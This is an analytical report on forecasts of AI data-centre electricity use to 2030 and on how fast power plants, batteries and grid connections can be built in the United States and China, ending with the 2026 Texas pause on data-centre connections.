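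The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable. The 5% increase is too small to mean much because both numbers are rounded. The new outlook attributes about three-quarters of the growth to AI. AI data centres would use an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. That is an average of 40 GW, more than Britain uses.

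### Estimates for AI alone

EPRI and Epoch AI estimated capacity rather than energy, and excluded conventional data centres. They put American AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW in 2030. Worldwide AI capacity would grow from 10 GW to more than 100 GW over the same period.

They checked the starting figure in two ways. First, AI servers used about 15% of the 415 TWh that all data centres used in 2024, or 7 GW on average. If the servers ran at 70% of capacity, their capacity was 10 GW. Second, Epoch AI's count of chips put the world's total in mid-2024 at the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100s. Each needed about 1,500 watts, including its share of the data centre's power, for a total of 6 GW. Computing power was doubling about every ten months, which suggests about 9 GW in 2025.

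For the growth rate, EPRI compared four approaches:

| Basis | Growth per year | World AI capacity in 2030 | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in installed AI chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Fastest plausible growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Technology companies' spending keeps rising at its 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Spending rises as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

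The growth rates in the last two rows are for yearly spending, not capacity. In the slowest case, companies buy about 10 GW in the first year and slightly more each year after, which adds up to roughly 60 GW. The same method gives about 120 GW for the row above, but EPRI's figure is 100 GW, so EPRI either rounded down a lot or allowed for something it doesn't mention.

The four approaches are less independent than they look, because they all start from the same 10 GW, and chip production, chip purchases and company spending are largely the same activity measured at different points. The American figures also depend on the assumption that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. EPRI cites a survey of large AI clusters in which the United States had 75% of the computing performance. With that share, the American figure in the first row would be 90 GW. EPRI itself warns that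 these projections are not robust evidence about the end of the decade.

RAND, an American research institute, published a much higher forecast in January 2025. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim extrapolated the growth in chip supply and projected that AI data centres would need 68 GW of capacity worldwide in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. These figures imply growth of about 69% a year from 2027 to 2030, almost the same rate as in EPRI's 140 GW row.

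Part of the gap between 140 GW and 327 GW comes from a difference in dates. EPRI's figure includes five years of growth from the start of 2025, which takes it only to the start of 2030. A sixth year of growth at 70% would raise it to about 240 GW by the end of 2030.

RAND's figure for 2027 would be hard to reach, and its figure for 2030 looks unachievable. Capacity would have to grow by about 134 GW in the final year, which is more than all the world's data centres have today and more than five times the capacity of the AI servers that current memory production could support in a year.

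According to EPRI, the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres of all kinds would use 6.7–12% of the country's electricity in 2028. They used 4.4%, or 176 TWh, in 2023.

EPRI gives two capacity ranges for this forecast, 45–90 GW and 74–132 GW. The higher range is probably right. If data centres use half their capacity on average, 74–132 GW comes to 324–578 TWh a year, which are 6.7% and 12% of the same national total, about 4,800 TWh. The lower range doesn't fit any single rate of use.

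The low end of the laboratory's forecast now seems more likely than the high end. If America still accounted for 45% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2025, as the IEA estimated for 2024, its data centres used about 220 TWh that year. Their use would have to grow by 14% a year, the pace the IEA projects for the world, to reach 324 TWh in 2028, and by 38% a year to reach 578 TWh.

### Why the forecasts differ

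Most of the apparent disagreement between the IEA and EPRI comes from comparing capacity with average use. The IEA expects the world's 120 GW of data-centre capacity to double by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. If data centres with 240 GW of capacity used 1,000 TWh a year, they would draw 114 GW on average, or 48% of their capacity. Headlines about the same forecast could therefore use either figure.

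The table makes the forecasts comparable. Where a source gives only capacity, average demand is estimated at 50% to 70% of that capacity. The lower share comes from the IEA's figures, and the higher is EPRI's assumption for AI.

| Forecast | What it covers | Published figure | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2030 | All data centres, world | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| IEA, 2030 | AI-focused data centres, world | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
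| EPRI, 2030 | AI, world | more than 100 GW | 50–70 GW or more |
| EPRI, 2030 | AI, United States | more than 50 GW | 25–35 GW or more |
| RAND, 2030 | AI, world | 327 GW | 164–229 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, 2028 | All data centres, United States | 6.7–12% of electricity | 37–66 GW |

The IEA and EPRI forecasts for AI roughly agree once both are expressed as averages. RAND's forecast is three to four times the IEA's, a gap too large for differences in units or definitions to explain. RAND assumed that chip supply would keep compounding, while the IEA assumed that shortages would slow its growth.

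How much of their capacity data centres will use is also a large uncertainty. If the extra 120 GW that the IEA expects by 2030 ran at 70% of capacity instead of about half, it would use about 740 TWh a year, bringing the world total to about 1,220 TWh. Chips are expensive, so owners have good reason to keep them busier than they do now.

Comparisons with power plants are misleading for a similar reason. EPRI puts US generating capacity at about 1,300 GW, so 50 GW of AI capacity would be about 4% of it. But American power plants produce 545 GW on average, and average AI demand of 25–35 GW would be 5–6% of that. Comparing capacities understates AI's share of electricity because data centres run more steadily than the average power plant.

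Definitions of AI electricity use also differ. If AI servers used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024, they used about 62 TWh, and 50% growth would have raised that to 93 TWh in 2025. The data centres that the IEA classes as AI-focused used around 150 TWh. The larger figure probably covers everything in those buildings, including cooling and ordinary servers, while the 15% covers only the AI servers. Neither figure includes the electricity used for AI work on ordinary processors.

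The highest numbers come from requests for grid connections, which are a poor guide to demand. In Texas, where the grid operator publishes its queue, large electricity users were asking to connect 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total rose to 130 GW by April 2025 and to more than 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand the Texas grid has ever served, from all its customers, is 85 GW.

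Requests for grid connections overstate future demand. Those in Texas alone add up to twice the world's present data-centre capacity, but developers join the queue long before they have chips, customers or finance, and the IEA expects only a limited and uncertain share of the projects to go ahead. Construction is a better guide. According to Portfolio, the AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite should reach about 50 GW when complete, about three times their capacity in September 2026.

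### Spending as a measure of scale

Capital spending is a second measure of how large AI has become. The IEA counts $715 billion announced for 2026 by the biggest cloud companies and newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. That is a little over 2% of American GDP (roughly $31 trillion) and about equal to Belgium's GDP. By comparison, the whole American energy sector invested slightly less than $600 billion in 2024.

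The comparison with Belgium somewhat overstates AI's economic scale. Some of the money pays for offices, warehouses and conventional computing. Belgium's GDP also measures value added in Belgium, whereas much of the $715 billion goes to chip factories, builders and equipment makers in many countries. The companies can buy what these suppliers produce, but they don't control an economy the size of Belgium's.

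The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers, while Epoch AI estimates $30 billion. If all $715 billion went on such sites, it would pay for 14–24 GW of capacity, in line with the shipments in the IEA's Base Case.

A gigawatt of AI data centre costs five to ten times as much as a gigawatt of nuclear power. An owner who has paid for the chips loses far more by leaving them idle than by paying high prices for electricity, so expensive power is unlikely to hold back demand by itself. The more serious risk is that investors stop paying for chips. The IEA expects the big companies' capital spending to use almost all of their operating cash flow in 2026. Large AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025.

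Spending also suggests that the Base Case may be too low. The agency's projection implies that the world will invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. Investment was $565 billion in 2025, so it would need to grow by 11% a year to reach that total. If it rose by 75% in 2026, as the big companies' budgets are doing, it would reach almost $1 trillion and then have to fall below that level to match the projection. A fall is possible, since shortages raise the price of equipment such as memory without adding capacity, but demand could well exceed the projection.

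### How long until AI uses as much electricity as the United States?

Suppose that AI-focused data centres used 150 TWh in 2025 and keep growing at a steady rate. The United States generated 4,772 TWh that year, about 32 times as much. The number of years it takes to grow 32-fold is:

- Years = ln(4,772 ÷ 150) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

At 50% growth a year, that takes 3.46 ÷ 0.405, or 8.5 years. The table also includes three other growth rates: the 17% at which all data centres grew in 2025, the 25% that the IEA's projection implies for AI, and a doubling every year.

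| Growth per year | Years needed | Date | Added in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 22 | about 2047 | 690 TWh |
| 25% | 15.5 | about 2041 | 950 TWh |
| 50% | 8.5 | about 2034 | 1,590 TWh |
| 100% | 5 | about 2030 | 2,390 TWh |

These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. They come from taking a single year's growth rate, or an assumed rate, and holding it constant however large AI becomes. Adding 50 TWh in 2025 was relatively easy because AI companies could buy a larger share of the world's chips and use spare capacity on existing grids. At the same growth rate, AI would have to add more than thirty times as much in the final year before it matched the United States.

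The IEA expects the world's total electricity use to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, Down To Earth reports. With 50% growth, AI alone would add almost one and a half times that in a single year (last column). At the IEA's price per gigawatt, the new data centres would cost at least $7 trillion, almost a quarter of today's American GDP, even if they all ran at full power all year. If the trend somehow continued for another five years, AI would use more electricity than the whole world generated in 2025.

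The rows with slower growth aren't forecasts either. Growth of 17% a year for 22 years would be remarkable for any large user of electricity, and AI's electricity use could level off well before then. It could also grow faster if machines took over building chip factories and power stations, since the limits the IEA describes come from industries that still depend on people. The calculation is mainly useful for checking claims. Anyone who says that AI will use as much electricity as the United States by the early 2030s is assuming growth of at least 50% a year, and should explain where the chips, money and power will come from.

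### The internet forecasts of 1999

People have predicted before that computers would use a large share of the electricity supply. Huber and Mills (1999), in the Forbes article *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, claimed that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that computers of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

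They were also wrong about how much electricity the internet was already using. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked each part of the estimate and concluded that it was about eight times too high, which would put the internet at roughly 1% of American electricity use. One mistake was assuming that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what a typical machine needed.

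The projection also failed because computers became much more efficient. Flat screens replaced bulky monitors, idle machines began to go to sleep automatically, and large data centres replaced badly run server rooms. Internet traffic grew enormously, but each unit of it needed less and less electricity. American data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2018, almost twenty years after the article appeared. Their share then more than doubled in five years, to the 4.4% that the laboratory reported for 2023.

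The AI forecasts have a better starting point. Estimates of how much electricity all data centres use today differ by about 60%, which is a large gap but far smaller than a factor of eight. The comparison on efficiency is less reassuring, because AI's electricity use has soared even though its efficiency has improved far faster than that of the computers of 2000.

Demand in the 2000s was limited partly because the internet served people, who can look at only one or two screens at a time. Demand for simple chatbots is limited in the same way. According to Kauf, with the electricity that data centres use today, they could write more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. She argues that the projected growth therefore depends on new uses such as agents, which can work for hours without anyone reading along. If companies can't find enough uses for agents that are worth the cost,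 AI's electricity use could level off, as data centres' use did after the early internet boom, even if the chips have already been ordered.

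## How fast power plants can be built

At its 2025 pace, AI's electricity use doubles every 1.7 years. No large country has ever expanded its whole electricity supply nearly that fast. The table shows the fastest sustained growth in the United States and China, calculated from official statistics, and each country's recent growth.

| | Growth in generation per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
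| United States, 1950–1973 | 7.8% | 9 years |
| China, 2000–2010 | 12% | 6 years |
| China, 2002–2007 | 15% | 5 years |
| China, 2010–2025 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| China, 2025 | 4.8% | 15 years |
| United States, January–September 2026 | about 3% | about 23 years |

American electricity generation rose from 334 TWh in 1950 to 1,864 TWh in 1973, while households bought air conditioners and utilities built ever larger plants. China's rose from 1,356 TWh in 2000 to 4,207 TWh in 2010, mostly by burning coal.

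The last row is an inference. UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity* (2026) reports that American renewable output rose by 10.8% in those nine months, and that renewables' share of all generation rose from 25.7% to 27.6%. These figures imply that total generation rose by about 3%. The IEA expects American consumption to grow more slowly over the whole of 2026, by close to 2%.

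China's electricity generation is growing by more terawatt-hours a year than any other country's. It rose by about 484 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, which is as much as all the world's data centres used that year on the IEA's estimate. In percentage terms, the United States grew faster for more than two decades after the war, though high percentages are easier to reach from a small base. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, puts China's growth at 6.6% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026). The council's Yang Kun calls China's recent growth rate "unprecedented among major economies", S&P Global reports, but the postwar American rate was higher.

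### What new capacity delivers

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025. The capacity factors in the table use each kind of plant's 2025 output and the average of its capacity at the start and end of the year. The output and capacity figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), except for the wind and solar additions, which come from pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

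| China, 2025 | Capacity added | Capacity factor | Average output to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 40 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 22% | 26 GW |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 91 GW | 48% | 44 GW |
| Hydroelectric | 13 GW | 38% | 5 GW |
| Nuclear | 1.6 GW | 90% | 1.5 GW |
| Total | 540 GW | | 117 GW |

The new plants could therefore supply about 117 GW on average, roughly twice the 55 GW by which generation grew. The increase was smaller because some of the new plants started up late in the year and the older thermal plants ran less. Thermal output fell by 0.7% even though thermal capacity grew by 6.3%, because China increasingly keeps coal plants in reserve for when the wind drops. China could get much more electricity from its existing plants by burning more coal.

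Chinese solar construction has since slowed sharply. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) puts additions at 124 GW in the first ten months of 2026. Developers had rushed to finish projects before the government ended guaranteed prices for new ones in mid-2025, so 315 GW was probably more than a normal year's additions. China's total power capacity still reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The average plant ran 214 fewer hours in those ten months than in the same period of 2025, a drop of 8%.

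Chinese construction is slowing because of policy and prices, and the country's factories could support much more. The government's target is 3,600 GW of wind and solar by 2035, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026). Reaching that from today's 2,040 GW takes about 170 GW a year, well under half of what China added in 2025.

American developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned 86 GW for 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). The planned capacity is 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. Batteries generate no electricity, so at typical American capacity factors of 25% for solar, 35% for wind and perhaps 40% for this mix of gas plants,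 the 86 GW would supply about 17 GW on average. The same method gives about 11 GW for the plants that opened in 2025, a tenth of the Chinese figure.

Plans also tend to slip. Halfway through 2025, developers still expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), but they fell short by a sixth. The same proportional shortfall would reduce the 86 GW to 71 GW.

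### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, that exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, which adds about 50% more power. Once builders have the turbines, they can finish a plant with gas turbines alone in a year or two and a combined-cycle plant in about three.

Three companies make most large gas turbines. The figures below for GE Vernova's orders come from Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026), and the rest come from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

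| | Orders and reservations | Yearly output | Backlog in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, September 2026 | 122 GW | about 20 GW | 6 |
| Siemens Energy, mid-2026 | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 4.5 |
| Mitsubishi, mid-2026 | 32–35 GW | – | – |

GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW a year earlier, so its queue has almost doubled. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. At that rate it would ship 12 GW a year, so the 20 GW in the table may be what its factories can make rather than what they are delivering. The company is now selling production slots for 2031, and more than half are taken. Siemens Energy quotes a shorter wait of about three years, perhaps because it is adding capacity and some of its customers want later delivery.

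Some of this demand may not lead to purchases. GE Vernova's total includes reservations as well as firm orders, and a customer unsure which manufacturer can deliver first has a reason to reserve a place with more than one.

The manufacturers have been slow to expand. In October 2025 GE Vernova was working towards 20 GW a year and saw no reason to expand further, according to Utility Dive (2025). It now plans to reach 30 GW a year in 2030, though an analyst told the same publication that the increase depends on more firm orders. Mitsubishi intends to double its 2024 capacity but says it won't immediately book twice as many orders.

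Turbine makers have good reason to be careful about expanding. In 2002 American developers opened about 57 GW of gas plants, nine times what they planned for 2026. Demand then fell short, several plant owners went bankrupt, and turbine makers were left with factories they didn't need. Expanding is also slow because the blades in the hottest part of a turbine are precision nickel-alloy castings that only a few foundries can make.

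### Solar panels and batteries

Solar equipment is plentiful. Chinese factories made 833 GW of solar cells in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, while the world installed 511 GW. Builders can finish a large solar farm in one to two years and a battery site in less. In most countries the slow steps are finding land, getting permission and connecting to the grid.

Forecasts for new American solar capacity in 2026 range from 43 GW (EIA) to 51 GW (S&P Global, 2026). American utility-scale batteries reached 55.7 GW at the end of September 2026, up 18.2 GW in a year, and owners plan to add another 24.3 GW by September 2027, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW* (2026). Developers increasingly put batteries next to new solar farms (EIA, *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing*, 2026).

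For a data centre that runs all night, the energy a battery can store (in GWh) matters more than its maximum output (in GW). In the autumn of 2026, the United States had just over 200 GWh of storage, enough for roughly three and a half hours at full output, according to The Vanguard USA's *SEIA* (2026), which covers a report by the Solar Energy Industries Association, a trade group. China had 167 GW and 435 GWh, enough for 2.6 hours, according to pv magazine's *China's energy storage fleet grows to 167 GW as utilization improves* (2026). Both countries have bought batteries mostly to shift midday solar power into the evening, and a constant load needs several times as many hours of storage.

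### Wind

Crews can build an onshore wind farm in a year or two once they have permission. A large manufacturing base enabled China to add 119 GW of wind power in 2025, while the United States added a little over 14 GW in each of its best years, 2020 and 2021. Wind is the only technology covered here whose American suppliers have too few customers. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company's wind orders fell sharply in the second quarter of 2026 because American demand for onshore turbines was weak.

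The delays come mostly from permits and politics. SunZia, a 3.65 GW wind farm in New Mexico that the EIA expected to open in 2026, depends on a long power line to Arizona. Its developers proposed the line in 2006 and got final federal approval in 2023, and construction then took about three years. Offshore projects are even more vulnerable to these delays. The federal government stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, for a month in 2025 when the project was about 80% complete.

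### Nuclear reactors

The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, together supply about 2.2 GW. Construction began in 2013, the second reactor opened in 2024, and the pair cost more than $30 billion. They were the first of their design in the country, and their builders had to rebuild skills and supply chains that had declined since the 1980s. Chinese companies usually need five to seven years per reactor because they build the same few designs repeatedly with experienced crews.

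China added only 1.6 GW of nuclear capacity in 2025. The government approved almost no reactors between 2016 and 2018 and few in the next couple of years, so not many were ready to open. It has approved about ten a year since 2022, so annual additions should rise to roughly 10 GW around the end of the decade.

Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building one, but there are few candidates. Owners are working to restart three in the United States: Palisades in Michigan, the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Their combined capacity is about 2.2 GW, roughly the power demand of one very large data centre. Most other closed American reactors are too far into demolition to restart.

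Small modular reactors, typically 300 MW or less, are meant to avoid the problems of giant one-off projects by moving most of the work into factories, but no factory produces them in volume yet. The most advanced Western project, at Darlington in Ontario, should have its first 300 MW unit running around 2030, with three more to follow. Even if that project goes well, small reactors can't supply much of AI's power before the mid-2030s.

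### An example: 50 GW of constant power

Suppose a country wants to supply 50 GW around the clock, a little less than the average output of all German power plants.

With gas, some plants will always be shut for maintenance or repairs. If each one is available 85% of the time:

- 50 GW ÷ 0.85 = 59 GW of plants
- In combined-cycle plants, about two-thirds of this, or 39 GW, is gas turbines

The United States would need more than nine years to build the plants at the rate planned for 2026, which is 6.3 GW a year, and one year at the rate it built in 2002. Making the gas turbines alone would take GE Vernova two years at full capacity, and a buyer who ordered them today would probably finish the last plant in the early to mid-2030s. The plants would burn about 7% of the gas that the United States now produces.

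Solar takes more arithmetic because most of the electricity has to pass through batteries. Suppose the panels can carry the load directly for eight hours a day, and the batteries lose 10% of what goes into them:

- 50 GW × 24 hours = 1,200 GWh needed per day
- 50 GW × 8 hours = 400 GWh straight from the panels
- 50 GW × 16 hours = 800 GWh from batteries, which takes 889 GWh of charging
- 400 + 889 = 1,289 GWh of solar output per day
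- At a capacity factor of 25%, 1 GW of panels produces 6 GWh per day
- 1,289 ÷ 6 = 215 GW of panels

This is only enough for an average day in a sunny place such as the American Southwest. If winter output is a third lower, the country needs about 320 GW of panels, and it still needs backup, probably gas, for cloudy weeks. The 215 GW of panels would cover an area about the size of Delaware.

The United States could install 215 GW of solar panels in five years at the rate planned for 2026, but 800 GWh of batteries would take longer. American companies installed 48.3 GWh in the first nine months of 2026, or about 64 GWh a year, and at that rate the batteries would take about 12 years. The solar association's forecast of 708 GWh in total by 2030 implies about 125 GWh a year, which would shorten that to a little over six years. Factories worldwide could already make about 3,000 GWh of batteries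 a year in 2024, mostly for cars, so the delay comes from how much storage people buy and install, and from American tariffs on Chinese batteries.

China's average solar capacity factor is only 13%, so China would need about 420 GW of panels for the same load. At the pace of the past twelve months, it could install them in just over two years. China added about 65 GW, or roughly 170 GWh, of storage in those twelve months, and at that pace the batteries would take about five years.

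Supplying 50 GW from nuclear power would take 56 GW of reactors at a 90% capacity factor, or about 50 large reactors. The closest precedent is France, whose government decided after the 1973 oil shock to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. By 1990 it had about 56 GW of reactors. That took 16 years with strong political support, a state-owned utility and a few standard designs. China could do it in about 11 years by approving ten reactors a year for five years and then taking six years to build the last batch.

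| | What to build | United States, at present rates | China, at present rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas (in China, mostly coal) | 59 GW | 9 years | 8 months |
| Solar with batteries | 215 GW (US) or 420 GW (China), plus 800 GWh | 12 years | 5 years |
| Nuclear | 56 GW | no large reactors opening | about 11 years |

Each figure assumes that the country gives all its construction of that type to this one load. No country would do that, but it would also use more than one technology. If the United States completed its 2026 plan every year, new plants of all types would together add an average of 50 GW after about three years. Their output would vary, so existing plants would have to fill the gaps.

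### What money and urgency can change

Egypt shows how fast a determined government can build power plants. After severe blackouts in 2014, it ordered three combined-cycle plants from Siemens, with 24 large gas turbines and a total capacity of 14.4 GW. Siemens says construction took 27.5 months, and the plants opened in mid-2018, about three years after the contract. Four such programmes at once would supply the 50 GW in the example.

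Egypt had advantages that a buyer in 2026 lacks. Turbine makers had spare capacity, so the equipment arrived quickly. One government chose the sites, approved the plants and bought the power. But it left Egypt with far more capacity than it needed for years afterwards, a mistake that might bankrupt a private company.

A buyer can overcome some obstacles by spending more. It can pay builders overtime, hire crews away from other projects, or accept less efficient machines that are available sooner. It can also outbid other turbine customers, but that only changes who gets the power. Jaffe reports that, according to Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, so much capacity has gone to data centres and the United States that other buyers have put off their decisions. A government can speed up permitting by changing the law, though people who live near the plants would be somewhat worse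 off.

Building more factories and training more workers takes longer. GE Vernova would need until 2030 to raise its annual output from 20 to 30 GW, even if it had enough orders to justify starting now. Higher pay will attract apprentices, but an American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

A nuclear builder has to pour the foundations, install the vessel, weld and inspect the pipes, and test each system before loading fuel, and most of these steps have to be done in order. With a new reactor design, builders also need to build a first unit to find the design's mistakes. France and China built quickly by repeating designs, not by rushing individual reactors. With unlimited money, a reasonable minimum today is perhaps one year for solar and batteries, two to three years for gas if turbines are available, and five years for a reactor design the crew has built before.

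### Will power hold back AI this decade?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company's biggest problem was now power rather than a shortage of chips, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. He was talking partly about finished buildings with electricity, which are scarcer than electricity itself. Still, Microsoft is one of the largest buyers of AI chips and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

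Power may be the limit because a developer can build a data centre in about two years, while new gas turbines may take three to five years to arrive. The grid and generating capacity are at their limits in some American regions, and some places have halted new data centres, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026). Most new American capacity is solar, which generates nothing at night. UA.News reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity sales, expects a net increase of only 11.6 GW in fossil and nuclear capacity by August 2029. Kauf attributes the IEA's nearly unchanged forecast for 2030 partly to bottlenecks in energy supply, though she also lists memory and chip packaging.

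Epoch AI argued the opposite in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), because AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than anyone else. The costs support this. The 59 GW of gas plants in the example would cost about $150 billion at $2,500 per kilowatt, an analyst's estimate reported by Utility Dive. The data centres they supply would cost $2–2.5 trillion at the IEA's price. Tripling the cost of the plants would therefore make the whole project only about 15% more expensive. A company facing those costs will buy small turbines, engines, batteries or whatever else is available, as SpaceX did with gas turbines in Memphis.

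Existing plants also have room to produce more. Between 1940 and 1944, American utilities raised their output by about 60% for the war effort while their capacity grew by less than 25%. They did it mainly by running plants harder, which raised the fleet's capacity factor from about 40% to 53%. The capacity factor today is about 42%, though the fleet now includes many solar and wind farms that can't run on demand. The spare output is mostly available outside the hottest and coldest hours of the year, so it is much more useful to a data centre that can use less power or switch to its own generators during those hours.

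Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations of how much AI there will be. EPRI's projection implies that American AI will use at least 25–35 GW on average in 2030. At the rate planned for 2026, the country would add that much supply in about two years, and the growth would be spread over four. Meeting this demand would be feasible but tight, since the rest of the economy also needs more electricity and old plants will close. RAND, however, projects 327 GW worldwide. If half of that were in the United States, AI there would draw 80–115 GW on average, more than all the supply the country would add by 2030 at the 2026 rate.

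Electricity generation looks unlikely to limit AI for the world as a whole. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that solar output alone will rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, or 68 GW on average. That is more than the growth the agency expects in electricity use by all data centres between 2025 and 2030. But most of the panels are in China and other countries where American AI companies build little, while most of the chips are in the United States.

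A shortage of power will probably delay many American projects and push some to other states or abroad, but it probably won't keep total AI capacity far below the IEA's or EPRI's forecasts for 2030. A shortage of chips may limit capacity first, because memory is so scarce. Stocks of unused equipment would help show which limit is tighter. AI companies will have chips in warehouses, as Nadella feared, if power is the tighter limit, and buildings connected to the grid but without servers if chips are.

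## Getting power to a data centre

A country can have plenty of power plants and still be unable to supply a particular site, because the lines and substations in between are full. Suppose two identical lines feed an area, each able to carry 1,000 MW, and the area's customers use 700 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one line, which would leave the other to carry everything. So only 300 MW is available for new customers, even though 1,300 MW of capacity is unused when both lines are working. A 500 MW data centre would have to wait for a third line, or agree to cut its use by 200 MW whenever a line fails.

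### From application to connection

Engineers look for limits like this in a connection study. They add the new load to a computer model of the grid, remove lines and plants one at a time, and check for overloads and low voltage. Then they list the upgrades the grid needs and estimate the cost of each. The developer signs a contract and pays a deposit, and the utility orders equipment and starts building.

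The interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting to connect to the grid. Utilities traditionally studied them one by one, which works badly when many drop out. If a developer who was going to pay for a new line withdraws, the utility may have to redo the studies for every project further back in the queue. Many grid operators now study projects in batches instead.

Dominion Energy, which supplies the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that a new site of more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Power plants also wait to connect to the grid, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied about five years earlier.

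New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries, according to the IEA, mostly because of permits and disputes over the route. Buyers in the United States waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The transformer lowers the voltage of a transmission line to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build each one to order from special steel and copper windings, and few factories can make the largest sizes. High-voltage switchgear, which cuts off a circuit when something goes wrong, can also take more than two years to arrive. Some of these waits overlap, since a utility can order a transformer while crews build the line.

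### The Texas pause

By August 2026, large electricity users in Texas were asking to connect 474 GW, twice as much as in January. Data centres accounted for about 90% of this, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The state's main grid served a record 91 GW on 22 July, Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

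On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect. Developers had to disclose their owners, finances, tax breaks, water and power use, and any power generation of their own. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, stopped letting new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on. It also postponed Batch Zero, its first study of large users as a group.

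The pause doesn't apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or to projects that supply all their own power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays, far fewer than the 1,800 in the headlines.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed in mid-November, and the first permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, though many people took the agency's move to mean that the freeze was over. While that pause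 lasts, a developer with a building permit still can't connect to the grid.

ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December, and its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, will discuss the results a week later. Even if the grid reopens then, it may soon close again. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, takes office on 19 January and has promised her own moratorium. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she wants it to last until legislators pass new laws.

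### How much of a queue is real

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data centre, so developers have reason to request more power than they need. A developer who wants one 500 MW data centre might apply in three places and build wherever the connection comes first. The queues then include 1,500 MW of demand, at least 1,000 MW of which will never exist. Other applicants hope to sell the site once it has a connection.

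Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, to discourage this. Applicants must now prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. They don't have to disclose duplicates in other states, so adding up the queues of different states will still give too high a total.

In September 2026 ERCOT sorted projects by how firm they were:

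| | Projects | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (the firmest) | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

The three groups add up to 497 GW, slightly more than the August total, but contain far fewer than 1,800 projects, so the two counts must differ in date or method. The firmest projects are less than half the size of the rest, which suggests that less certain requests are more ambitious. An excluded project could still get built later.

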